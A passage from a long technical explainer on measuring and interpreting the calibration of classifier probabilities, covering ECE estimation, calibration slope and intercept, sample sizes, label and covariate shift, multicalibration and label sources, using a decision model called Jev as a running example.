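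*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) compares cases with neighbouring scores. The method sorts the cases by score, subtracts the score from the outcome in each case, multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the signs of neighbouring differences are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. The result approximates the squared ECE without systematically overstating it.

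An estimate that avoids the bias is still noisy. Chatterjee and Barber's variance formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.005 for a calibrated model with 1,000 scores near 0.8. A model whose scores were all off by 0.07 would have a squared ECE of the same size. With 1,000 labels, the method can therefore miss an error that comparing the mean score with the accuracy would catch.

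### Scores that differ by almost nothing

Even with unlimited data, ECE can jump after a tiny change in a model's predictions. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two equally common cases, one always positive and one always negative. A model that returns 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead returns 0.501 for the positive case and 0.499 for the negative one, its ECE jumps to 0.499, because cases at 0.501 are always positive and cases at 0.499 never are. A binned estimate would be about 0.5 with an even number of equal-width bins, which puts an edge at 0.5, between the two predictions, and zero with an odd number.

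When a model's scores are finely spaced, nearly every score occurs only once, so the data can't show whether the outcome frequency jumps between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that no method can reliably estimate the squared ECE of such a model for every population, however many labels there are. For scores around 0.5, an estimate's average error can be at least 0.125. By comparison, a model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has a squared ECE of only 0.0025. Practical estimates work because real frequencies usually change gradually with the score.

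Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model calibrated. In their example it is 0.001, since moving both scores back to 0.5 is enough. A related quantity, the smooth calibration error, is easier to estimate. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) writes it as the largest possible value of

E[σ(p) × (p − y)]

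where p is the score, y is the outcome, E is the average over all cases, and σ is a weighting function whose slope never exceeds 1. The function looks for scores that are consistently too high or too low, but it can't switch from one weight to a very different one between 0.499 and 0.501. Without the limit on the slope, the formula gives the ECE. Błasiok and colleagues recommend two measures of this family for practical use. Anyone who keeps to ordinary bins should, they advise, shift all the edges by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which makes it an upper bound on the distance.

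A small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to tickets. Three quarters of the tickets are urgent, and the model returns 0.749 for the urgent ones and 0.751 for the others. Its distance from calibration is at most 0.001, but a program that rushes tickets above 0.75 rushes all the non-urgent tickets and none of the urgent ones.

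Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, sums the differences between outcome and score within every possible interval of scores and divides each sum by the total number of cases. The error is the largest result in absolute value. It equals the largest difference between any two values of the running total, including its start at zero, divided by the number of cases. In the table the running total falls from +4 to −41, so the error is 45 / 1,000 = 0.045, between the overall gap and the ECE. The error also limits how much miscalibration can harm a program that acts on a threshold. If a single mistake causes a loss of at most 1, correcting the scores with any order-preserving function would reduce the program's average loss by at most twice the cutoff error, here 0.09.

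Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that users might also want corrections that don't preserve order. They also prove that no measure can both protect a program that acts on exact probabilities and go to zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows. They therefore let the program round the probability before acting on it, and build a new measure around that. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for ECE. For a program with a threshold, the cutoff error has the most direct meaning, and it can be estimated from moderate samples. *TypedBench* goes further and recommends judging the probabilities by the losses from the decisions they lead to.

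A reliability diagram should accompany any calibration metric. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) reports two models that both ECE and the paper's own metric ranked wrongly, but whose reliability diagrams showed the difference.

### Slope and intercept

Medical researchers often summarise calibration with the slope and intercept of the log-odds line that defines weak calibration, which are ideally 1 and 0. Fitted to the 1,000 messages, the line has a slope of 0.79 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.95), so the scores are too extreme. With only two parameters, the line can't match the results at all three scores exactly. It predicts that 91%, 75% and 58% of the messages at those scores are right, but the actual shares are 92%, 70% and 62%. The line therefore understates the error at 0.80, the worst-calibrated score.

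The fitted intercept is −0.01, close to the ideal value of 0, although the classifier is overconfident by four points on average, because the slope is fitted too and compensates for the error. To measure the average error, *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, which it calls calibration in the large. For the messages, this intercept is −0.32. Published tables may contain either intercept, so readers need to know which one they have.

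A calibration slope of 1 isn't enough to show that a model is calibrated. If a model's log-odds are all too high by 1, its slope is still exactly 1, but only 27% of the cases it scores at 0.50 are positive. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

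The sign of the intercept can also be misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −1.83, and concludes that its model underestimates the risk of diabetes. With those values, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real frequency of about 14%, so the model overestimates the risk. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* also links negative intercepts to overprediction. The diabetes paper's ECE of 0.341 is further evidence of overestimation. Only 14% of its patients had the disease, so underestimation could account for at most 0.14 of that error.

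Jev's probabilities in the crash-report study were too high on average and not spread out enough. Tang and Zheng give a slope of 1.63, which means that real differences between the reports, measured in log-odds, were 1.63 times as large as Jev's probabilities suggested.

### How many labels a check needs

The number of labels depends on how precisely the tester wants to know the real frequency. For a frequency p and a margin of m, a 95% interval takes about

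n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases. To know a rate of 90% to within 3 points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 cases. All of them have to come from the same score band. If one message in 20 scores around 0.90, a random sample needs about 7,700 labelled messages to supply 384 of them. Labelling more cases from the bands that matter, and reweighting them afterwards, reduces the work.

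Rare categories need more cases because the margin of error has to be smaller. A margin of 3 points is useless for a category with a 1% share, and knowing that share to within 0.3 points takes about 4,200 cases. Medical researchers instead base sample size on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a stricter preference for more than 250 events and 250 non-events, and finds simulations more reliable than such rules. For a category with a 1% share, getting 100 events takes about 10,000 randomly chosen cases.

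A small sample can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 sets of 100 covid patients, drawing their outcomes from a model's predicted probabilities. The calibration curves still scattered widely around the diagonal.

A program that only needs to know whether answers above a threshold are reliable enough can use fewer labelled cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, calculates that checking a threshold meant to deliver 95% accuracy takes at least 58 labelled cases above it. A model that is right exactly 95% of the time gets 58 answers in a row right about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect record on fewer cases is weak evidence that a model's accuracy is above 95%.

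### Intervals and tests

Each share in a reliability diagram needs an interval. The simplest one, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, fails for shares near 0% or 100%. If 20 out of 20 answers are right, it runs from 100% to 100%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) names two standard replacements, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the result is consistent with a score of 0.99 or 0.85. The table of 1,000 messages uses Wilson intervals. The scores 0.95 and 0.80 lie outside their intervals, and 0.60 lies inside its interval.

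For metrics without a simple formula, the same guide suggests the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test cases with replacement and recomputes the metric on each one. This can inflate ECE, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. For the calibrated model with 50 cases per bin, the true ECE is zero, the measured ECE is about 0.045, and the bootstrap samples average about 0.064.

A calibration test checks whether the data would be plausible if the model were calibrated. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is common in medicine, divides each group's gap by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. For the three groups of messages, the sum is about 28.6. If the model were calibrated, the sum would average 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

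The test result depends as much on the number of cases as on the size of the error. If a model gives 100 cases a score of 0.90 and 80 of them are right, the squared ratio is 11.1. The ratio is also 11.1 if a model gives 10,000 cases a score of 0.90 and 8,900 are right. The test rejects calibration equally strongly for both models, although the first makes twice as many mistakes as its score implies and the second makes 11 per hundred instead of 10. A program that accepts answers scored above 0.8 would still accept the second model's answers if their scores were corrected to 0.89.

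In a small sample, by contrast, a test can miss a large error. If a classifier assigns 0.90 to 20 cases and gets 16 right, the error is as large as in the first example, but a calibrated classifier would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so a test does not reject calibration. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer research, warns against treating a non-significant Hosmer–Lemeshow test as proof of calibration. An interval for the error is more useful because it shows how large the error may be. For the 10,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the user can decide whether an error of that size matters.

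All these calculations assume independent cases. Belebele, the largest dataset in Deußer and colleagues' test, supplied 109,800 answers, but these come from 900 reading questions, each asked in 122 language varieties. A question with a faulty label counts 122 times, and confidence intervals that treat the answers as independent will be too narrow.

### Low ECE in rare categories

ECE weights every case equally, so the many cases that clearly don't belong to a rare category dominate it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages report a security incident. The classifier gives 100 messages a probability of 0.90 and the other 9,900 a probability of 0.005. Of the 100 messages given 0.90, only 30 report an incident. The other 70 incidents are among the 9,900, where the real frequency is 0.7%. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.008, which looks excellent. But a security team that trusted the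 0.90 would expect 10 false alarms among those 100 messages and get 70.

Something similar happened when Deußer and colleagues tested models on 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, 4.9% of which were void under German law. The open model Qwen had an ECE of 0.070 and Jev had 0.264. But Qwen never gave a void clause a probability above 0.5, so a program using that threshold would have caught none of them. Returning zero for every clause would have given an ECE of 0.049, lower than either model's. Jev's ECE must come mostly from probabilities that were too high, since predictions that are too low can contribute at most 0.049.

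*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) found the same pattern across many datasets. Of the 21 classifiers compared, one that always predicted the average had the best average rank on a measure similar to ECE, but most of the others beat it on logarithmic loss. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that uses a statistical test to judge how far predictions depart from the observed data, so its scale doesn't change when one category is rare.

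The security team can also check only the flagged messages. With 30 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval for the true rate is 22% to 40%, so a hundred labels are enough to rule out 90%. These labels don't cover the 70 incidents the classifier missed, and counting those would require labels from the other 9,900 messages.

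## Calibrated on which population

A company that labels 1,000 of its own messages learns how a classifier's scores behave on its own messages. TypeSafe can run the same check on whatever cases it has collected, but Jev's customers will send other cases. Molas concludes that Jev's probabilities cannot be calibrated for everyone who uses them. The argument, in a short post of 23 September 2026, has four steps:

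1. Calibration is a match between scores and outcomes in a particular population.
2. Jev returns the same score to every customer who sends the same input with the same question.
3. Customers' populations differ.
4. So a score that matches one customer's outcomes may not match another's.

Step 4 only means that good calibration at one company doesn't guarantee good calibration at the next. The post's title, *Jev can't be calibrated*, is a stronger claim.

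Jev can return different scores for the same input. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared four runs over the same 500 examples from each of five datasets. Jev picked the same answer at least 96% of the time, but between 13% and 81% of the lists of probabilities changed, depending on the dataset, with differences of up to 0.29. Nothing suggests that these variations depend on who the customer is, so they don't help Jev fit each customer's population.

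The earlier example, a classifier that gives 0.7 both to outage reports (90% urgent) and to refund requests (50% urgent), shows how the argument works in numbers. Three companies use it:

| Company | Outage reports among tickets scored 0.7 | Refund requests among tickets scored 0.7 | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 58% |

The score of 0.7 is calibrated at company A, too low at B and too high at C, so no single replacement value would be calibrated at all three.

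Populations can also differ without harming calibration. If a fourth company gets twice as many tickets scored 0.7 as company A, but with the same even mix, 70% of them will still be urgent. Calibration fails only if companies differ in the kinds of ticket that share a score, or in how often the same kind of ticket is urgent. Molas's third step needs this condition, and checking whether real customers meet it takes data.

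### When a category becomes more common

Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank that sorts incoming messages and passes the doubtful ones to a person. When the bank set up the system, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are. If complaints and other messages each read as they did before, only the base rates have changed. Researchers call this label shift or prevalence shift, and it has an exact correction.

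The correction is easiest to write in odds, p / (1 − p), so that a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message belongs to a category are:

odds after reading = base-rate odds × (frequency of such a message inside the category / frequency outside it)

Under label shift, the fraction in brackets is the same in both populations. Dividing the equation for the new population by the one for the old population removes it:

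new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a spam filter returns only two scores, 0.90 and 0.10. Its maker tests it on 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 ordinary ones. The filter gives 0.90 to 900 of the spam emails and 100 of the ordinary ones, and 0.10 to the rest, so both scores are calibrated on this test set. A customer then runs it on 10,000 emails, 2% of which are spam. At the same rates, 180 of the 200 spam emails and 980 of the 9,800 ordinary ones get 0.90. Only 180 of these 1,160 emails, or 15.5%, are spam. The formula gives the same answer, because the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and multiplying the score's odds of 9 by 0.0204 gives odds of about 0.184, which is a probability of 0.155.

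The filter's accuracy is 90% in both populations, and its AUC is also the same because AUC depends only on how the scores are spread within each category. A customer who tracked only these two figures would not notice that about 84 of every 100 emails in the spam folder were legitimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a general pattern in which calibration degrades faster than accuracy under distribution shift, and base-rate changes are a clear example.

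For the bank, the scores are too low instead. The base-rate odds of a complaint rise from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6, so a message scored 0.30 for "complaint" should now get 0.72. A classifier with a threshold between those two values would miss the message.

With more than two categories, the user multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. The message from the beginning had probabilities of 0.82 for billing, 0.13 for technical and 0.05 for sales. If billing messages fall from 60% to 30% of the total, technical ones rise from 30% to 60% and sales stay at 10%, the corrected probabilities are 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07.

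The correction works only if each category's inputs look the same in both populations. This is doubtful at the bank, because most of the extra complaints will be about the outage, and the old complaints were about other things. The user also has to know both base rates. A company can estimate its own by labelling a random sample, but the old base rate has to come from the population on which the scores were calibrated, and nobody outside TypeSafe knows that population for Jev. Tang and Zheng point out that TypeSafe also doesn't publish results on public benchmarks, which could have served as a substitute.

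### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose company A replaces its classifier with one that gives outage reports 0.9 and refund requests 0.5. If outage reports later rise from 50% to 80% of these tickets, the share of urgent tickets rises from 70% to 82%. The scores stay correct, because outage reports are still urgent 90% of the time and refund requests 50%. Applying the correction for the new base rate would wrongly change 0.9 to 0.95 and 0.5 to 0.66.

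The same rise in urgent tickets can therefore call for a correction or for none. The user has to know what stayed the same:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How common each category is | What the inputs in each category look like | Half of one company's email is spam, and 2% of another's |
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | How likely each answer is for a given input | More outage reports, fewer refund requests |
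| Concept shift | How likely each answer is for a given input | Possibly everything else | The support desk starts treating every refund request as urgent |

How the label is produced helps identify the kind of shift. If staff decide whether a ticket is urgent by reading it, the text largely determines the label, so a new mix of tickets is closer to covariate shift. A spammer decides to send spam before writing the email, so an increase in the number of spammers is closer to label shift, provided the new ones write like the old ones. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift.

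All three can happen at one company from one month to the next, so a calibration test applies to the period in which its cases arrived. The classifier can change too. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask Jev* that users can request a fixed version of Jev by its full name, but that TypeSafe does not state how long it will keep old versions. Iqbal and colleagues, who reached Jev through the cloud company Cloudflare, could not fix the version. A company in that position might see its scores drift without knowing whether its customers or the model had changed.

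### A probability that is right for every input

A defender of Jev could reply that a good enough model avoids the problem. Suppose the score equals the true probability for every input. Then all inputs scored 0.7 have a true probability of 0.7, and so does any mixture of them. Companies A, B and C could receive these tickets in any proportions and the score would stay calibrated at each. The third step of Molas's argument would be true, but the conclusion would not follow from it.

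The reply requires that the same input have the same chance of being urgent at every company. Users can help meet this condition by adding facts about their company to the input, such as its refund policy or that 2% of its email is spam. Two companies that do this no longer send Jev the same input, so a good model could give each a different score, and step 2 is no longer an obstacle. Jev may not use such facts well, though. Molas mentions a test in which it gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of heads, and *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) found Jev's Choice answers less well calibrated than its Noul and Score answers on questions with a known true probability.

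An ordinary calibration test can't show that a model has this property. The classifier that gives 0.7 to both outage reports and refund requests passes the test at company A, and so would a model with the right probability for each ticket. Distinguishing them requires testing the two kinds of ticket separately or testing at a company with a different mix. Testing every input separately would mean checking for strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian.

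The condition fails whenever the answer depends on something that isn't in the input. An email reading "Your invoice is attached, please pay by Friday" is probably genuine at a firm that buys from the sender and probably fraudulent at one that doesn't. Adding a list of suppliers to the input would help with that email, but no company can write down everything its staff know. The condition also fails when companies apply different rules to the same facts, or when one company changes its rules.

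Molas's argument is therefore sound as a warning but too strong as an impossibility claim. When the text alone answers the question, such as whether a message is in French, everyone can use the same probabilities. For questions such as whether an email is fraudulent, calibration also depends on the base rate and on facts missing from the text, so a company learns little from a calibration test on someone else's email.

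### Calibration within many groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups at the same time. This is a stronger requirement than being calibrated overall and a weaker one than being right for every input. The groups can overlap, so one ticket might count as an outage report, a message in German and a message from a business customer. The motive was fairness, because a model of loan repayment can be calibrated on average and still underestimate repayment for one part of the population at every score.

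*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains how to make average predictions match observed frequencies within groups. The tester finds a group where the two differ, shifts the predictions in that group by the difference, and then looks for the next such group. A group may consist of the cases in some category that got a particular score.

Each shift lowers the Brier score, a measure of squared error, by the group's share of all cases times the square of the difference. At company A, raising the score of outage reports from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the Brier score of the tickets scored 0.7 by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. Lowering the score of refund requests to 0.5 reduces it by another 0.02, so the total falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The process has to end because the Brier score can't go below zero.

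The labelled data needed for multicalibration grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so checking a thousand groups instead of ten only triples that factor. But the amount needed also grows as the rarest group gets rarer, and the guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is for collections of large groups. It can therefore cover groups such as outage reports and refund requests, but not each customer separately.

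After the two shifts, the scores are right at companies A, B and C, so calibration within groups offers some protection in untested populations. The usual way to carry results from one population to another is to reweight the labelled cases. Outage reports make up 80% of tickets at company B and 50% at company A, so each of A's outage reports counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times and each refund request counts 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times. The weighted share of urgent tickets is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82, as in the table. Reweighting requires a sample of B's tickets but not their labels.

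Kim, Kern and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model calibrated within suitable groups can do without that sample. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends the result, explains that the model's average prediction in a new population will be close to the true average, even if that population was unknown during training, as long as the weights that turn the old population into the new one belong to the class that the model's groups cover. This is because the average error in the new population is a weighted sum of the errors within the groups, which are all near zero. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) defines it as a small bias on any later population within a broad class of unknown shifts.

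The guarantee covers only the average, which is enough for forecasting workload but not for setting a threshold. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a stronger theorem, under which calibration within groups also carries over to the new population. All of these results assume covariate shift, so they don't apply if the new company would label the same ticket differently. They also depend on which groups the model's maker chose. If company D's refund requests are mostly about cancelled flights, which are nearly always urgent, and the maker didn't make flights a group, the score of 0.5 will be too low for those requests.

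### Which group one case belongs to

The defender's reply relied on a true probability for each input, but it isn't obvious that data can ever supply one. A classifier scores a message by its resemblance to other messages, and every message belongs to many groups in which the label occurs at different rates. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these groups the reference class problem.

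Roth and Tolbert quote a version about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. Alfred is the only one who is both. The chance that Alfred did not pay is 99% going by the whole audience, 33% going by the Canadians and 10% going by the scouts. (These particular numbers contain a way out. If only 10 people paid, the 9 scouts and the 2 Canadians can't all be different people, so a Canadian scout must have paid, and that is Alfred. With 20 paying visitors, the deduction would fail and the conflict would remain.)

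The group of people exactly like Alfred contains only Alfred. Training a classifier doesn't remove the problem, because a trained model also groups cases by resemblance, in ways nobody chose explicitly. Roth and Tolbert leave open whether a probability for a single case is a coherent idea.

Roth and Tolbert argue that, given enough cases, two companies or two models can't assign very different probabilities to thousands of cases with no way to decide between them. Suppose two models match all the frequencies anyone has checked, but on 1,000 of 10,000 tickets the first gives much higher probabilities of "urgent", averaging 0.70 against 0.40. The share of those 1,000 tickets that are urgent can't be close to both averages. If staff label a sample and find 45%, the first model is off by 0.25 on this group, and lowering its scores there by 0.25 reduces its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.25², or about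 0.006. The procedure then looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each round improves at least one model, so the procedure has to stop, and it stops only when the models rarely differ by much.

For two models with a Brier score of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 labelled cases are enough to bring their predictions within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. This number doesn't depend on the amount of information in each case, so the method is suitable for text. But the labelled cases have to come from the population the models will be used on. Companies B and C could each follow the procedure and end up with different models. That isn't a defect, since their tickets differ, but it supports Molas's point that someone has to look at the local data. Two models that agree on a ticket may also both be wrong about it, so the problem remains for individual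 tickets.

A user still has to decide which groups to check. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, suggests that the choice depends on what is at stake. Höltgen proves that a user can predict the total gain or loss from a series of decisions if mean calibration holds within each set of cases with the same possible gains and losses.

In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, so taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 25%. As long as the losses are the same every day, ordinary calibration at each score is enough. If getting wet were worse on windy days, the forecasts would also have to be calibrated on windy days and on calm days separately. By the same reasoning, a support desk that loses more when it neglects a business customer should check its scores for business customers separately,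 even if they look calibrated for all customers together.

### How much shift has harmed calibration in tests

In 2019, well before decision models existed, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data, some of which they shifted step by step away from the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, and the models that were better calibrated on the original data were not usually better calibrated on the shifted data.

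For Jev, the closest thing to a test across many customers is Guo and colleagues' study of misbehaving AI systems, in which pooling the benchmarks hid large errors. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and each benchmark, like each customer, has its own cases and share of positives. The median ECE on single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples explain part of that, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074. Still, on 24 of 31 benchmarks the error was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

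Guo and colleagues trace the error mainly to base rates. Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUC of 0.905, but its average probability missed the benchmark's actual share of positives by a median of 0.125. Molas predicts this pattern, in which a score is calibrated on a pool of populations but not on each population in it. However, the benchmarks also differ in the question and in the source of the labels, so the mix of cases may not explain all of the error.

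To isolate the effect of base rates, Iqbal and colleagues redrew the test cases in five public datasets so that the categories became more or less common. Two datasets cover requests to digital assistants, and the others cover sentiment in financial news, hate speech and question types. The cases within each category stayed the same, so this is pure label shift. As a control, they also redrew the cases without any shift, which alone raised the measured ECE by up to 1.4 points.

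Moderate shifts had a small average effect, mostly below 1.5 points of ECE. Jev's ECE rose at most about a point more than that of DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on each dataset. The gap widened with stronger shifts. On hate speech, Jev's ECE rose by 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.7. Some other models, including a simple one based on word counts, lost more calibration than Jev on certain datasets.

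The differences between tasks were much larger than the effect of shift. Before the base rates were changed, Jev's ECE was 0.007 on one of the two datasets of assistant requests and 0.279 on hate speech. This fits the idea that one set of probabilities can work for everyone when the text leaves little doubt about the answer. A company that moderates comments would learn almost nothing about its own scores from a test on assistant requests.

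Both studies also tried to correct the base rates without labels. The procedure starts from the model's average probability for each category, which stands in for the unknown old base rate. It applies the base-rate correction to every new case, averages the corrected probabilities to re-estimate the base rates, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

In the test by Iqbal and colleagues, a correction that started from Jev's own average probabilities lowered its ECE by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. Starting from the dataset's true base rates made calibration worse. On financial news, the ECE was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with Jev's own averages and 0.172 with the true rates. Jev gave the neutral category an average of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, and the formula adjusted for this bias as if the population had changed.

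On the benchmarks of Guo and colleagues, the same kind of correction lowered the F1 score from a median of 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. F1 combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are right. The score probably fell because these benchmarks did not meet the assumption of label shift, whereas Iqbal and colleagues designed their test to meet it. They call their results an optimistic case for this kind of correction, since the inputs within each category also change in real deployments.

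Some individual shifts also have large effects, even though the average effect is small. Iqbal and colleagues set a threshold at which Jev would answer about 80% of cases, then measured how often those answers were wrong after each shift. The average error rate barely changed over many shifts, but one moderate shift on hate speech raised the error rate by 22 points. A company goes through one shift at a time, so its error rate could rise much more than the average over hundreds of simulated shifts.

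## Calibrated against whose answers

A calibration claim depends on the source of the correct answers as well as on the population. Two testers who run the same tickets through the same classifier can measure different calibration errors if one takes the answers from the support desk's files and the other asks people to read the tickets and label them.

The usual sources of correct answers are later events, official records, human judgments and larger models. Take the emails to which a classifier gives a 0.8 probability of being a scam. If that score is calibrated, its meaning depends on the labels:

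| Source of the labels | What a calibrated 0.8 means |
|---|---|
| Later events | 80% of these emails turn out to come from fraudsters |
| Official records | The company's case files list 80% of them as fraud |
| Human judgments | People who read them call 80% of them scams |
| A larger model's answers | The larger model calls 80% of them scams |

These shares can differ widely for the same emails. A victim who never reports the loss leaves no case file, and a well-written scam can fool both a reader and a large model.

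### Later events and official records

Weather forecasters check their probabilities against later events. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Few classification tasks can be checked this way. A support desk that rushes every ticket that looks urgent never finds out how much harm a delay would have done, and no later event settles whether a review is positive.

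Official records are plentiful, but people compile them for their own purposes. The Global Terrorism Database lists up to three types of attack per incident. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeats seven published political science studies with Jev. One of those studies scores answers only against the first type listed, so an answer that names the second type counts as wrong.

A model may also have seen public records during training. Denney and DiGiuseppe had Jev rate 171 countries on 53 indicators of democracy, given only the country's name and the question. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of V-Dem, a project that collects expert assessments, compared with 0.63 for the older GPT-4o. But V-Dem released this version of its data after GPT-4o's training and before Jev's, so Jev may partly have remembered the answers.

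### Human judgments, and what to do when people disagree

For questions about the tone or meaning of a text, readers are the natural source of labels, but they make mistakes too. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) used Jev to check 9,081 doubtful matches between a shop's products and competitors' listings. Only one of them already had a human decision. The reviewer had accepted a roll as a match for a listing of the same brand at twice the width. Jev gave that match a probability of 0.06, and paddo also concluded that the products didn't match. A calibration test that used the reviewer's label would have counted this sensible score as badly wrong.

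Often there is no single human answer. Suppose ten annotators read the message "Our export has been slow since Monday, can someone look?" and seven call it urgent. For a hundred messages with the same split, every majority label is "urgent", so a model calibrated against majority labels has to return 1.0. Only 70% of the individual votes are "urgent", so a model calibrated against those votes has to return 0.7. Each model is off by 30 percentage points when measured by the other standard.

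The first score is the probability that a panel of ten would call the message urgent, and the second is the probability that one randomly chosen annotator would. A company that wants to predict how a single employee will handle the message needs the second.

Most datasets have only a few labels per case, and the way testers combine them also changes the target. If each reader independently calls the message urgent with a probability of 0.7, the share of "urgent" labels is:

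| How testers produce the label | Share labelled urgent |
|---|---|
| One reader | 70% |
| Majority of three readers | 78% |
| Majority of five readers | 84% |
| Two readers, dropping cases where they disagree | 84% |

The last figure is the chance that both say "urgent" divided by the chance that they agree, or 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09). Dropping disagreements removes 42% of these messages from the test, and a model that returns 0.7 for the rest will look underconfident.

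Published tests use several of these methods. For tweets about content moderation, Denney and DiGiuseppe kept only those that two trained assistants had labelled the same way, which was 93.9% of the 2021 sample and 85.6% of the 2023 sample. For tweets about the US Supreme Court, the reference was the mean of three experts' ratings. When each question was asked once, Jev's ECE was lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks that involved reading a text and had a categorical human label. The open model Qwen3.8-27B did better than Jev on the four tasks that compared pairs of texts, but Jev did better on three of the four labelling tasks.

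When models agree poorly with people, noisy labels may not be the only cause. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared language models' grades for the helpfulness of chatbot replies with human ratings. All the models that generate text, from the cheapest to the most expensive, reached a correlation of 0.43 to 0.44. The study first attributed this shared limit to noise in the human ratings. Six decision models then did better, one of them reaching 0.498, so noise was probably not the whole explanation, although the intervals overlapped.

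*Beyond Ranking* (2026) measured how relevant a document is to a query using graded judgments by assessors from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. None of the models it tested, including Jev, had calibrated probabilities by that standard. Jev's probabilities were still useful for deciding how many results to keep. A rule based on them had an F1 of 0.638, against 0.630 for a threshold tuned on labelled data.

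### Larger models as the reference

TypeSafe evaluated Jev using the predictions of "the largest, smartest, and most expensive external models" as reference probabilities, according to the launch post passage that Islam quotes. According to paddo, these models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and Jev was scored on agreement with their average, which does not show that an answer is correct.

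*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports TypeSafe's statement that training optimises Jev's probabilities against outcomes, but TypeSafe has not published what counts as an outcome. If the training data are all synthetic, as Constantin reports, the outcomes can hardly be later events, because no real events follow an invented support ticket. Agreement with two large models would not show that the outcomes used in training were perfect, even if they were.

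A small example shows what a test against a larger model can miss. A company has 1,000 tickets, and a small model returns exactly the same probabilities of "urgent" as a large one:

| Kind of ticket | Tickets | Large model | Small model | Share staff marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage reports | 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Threats to cancel | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Other | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |

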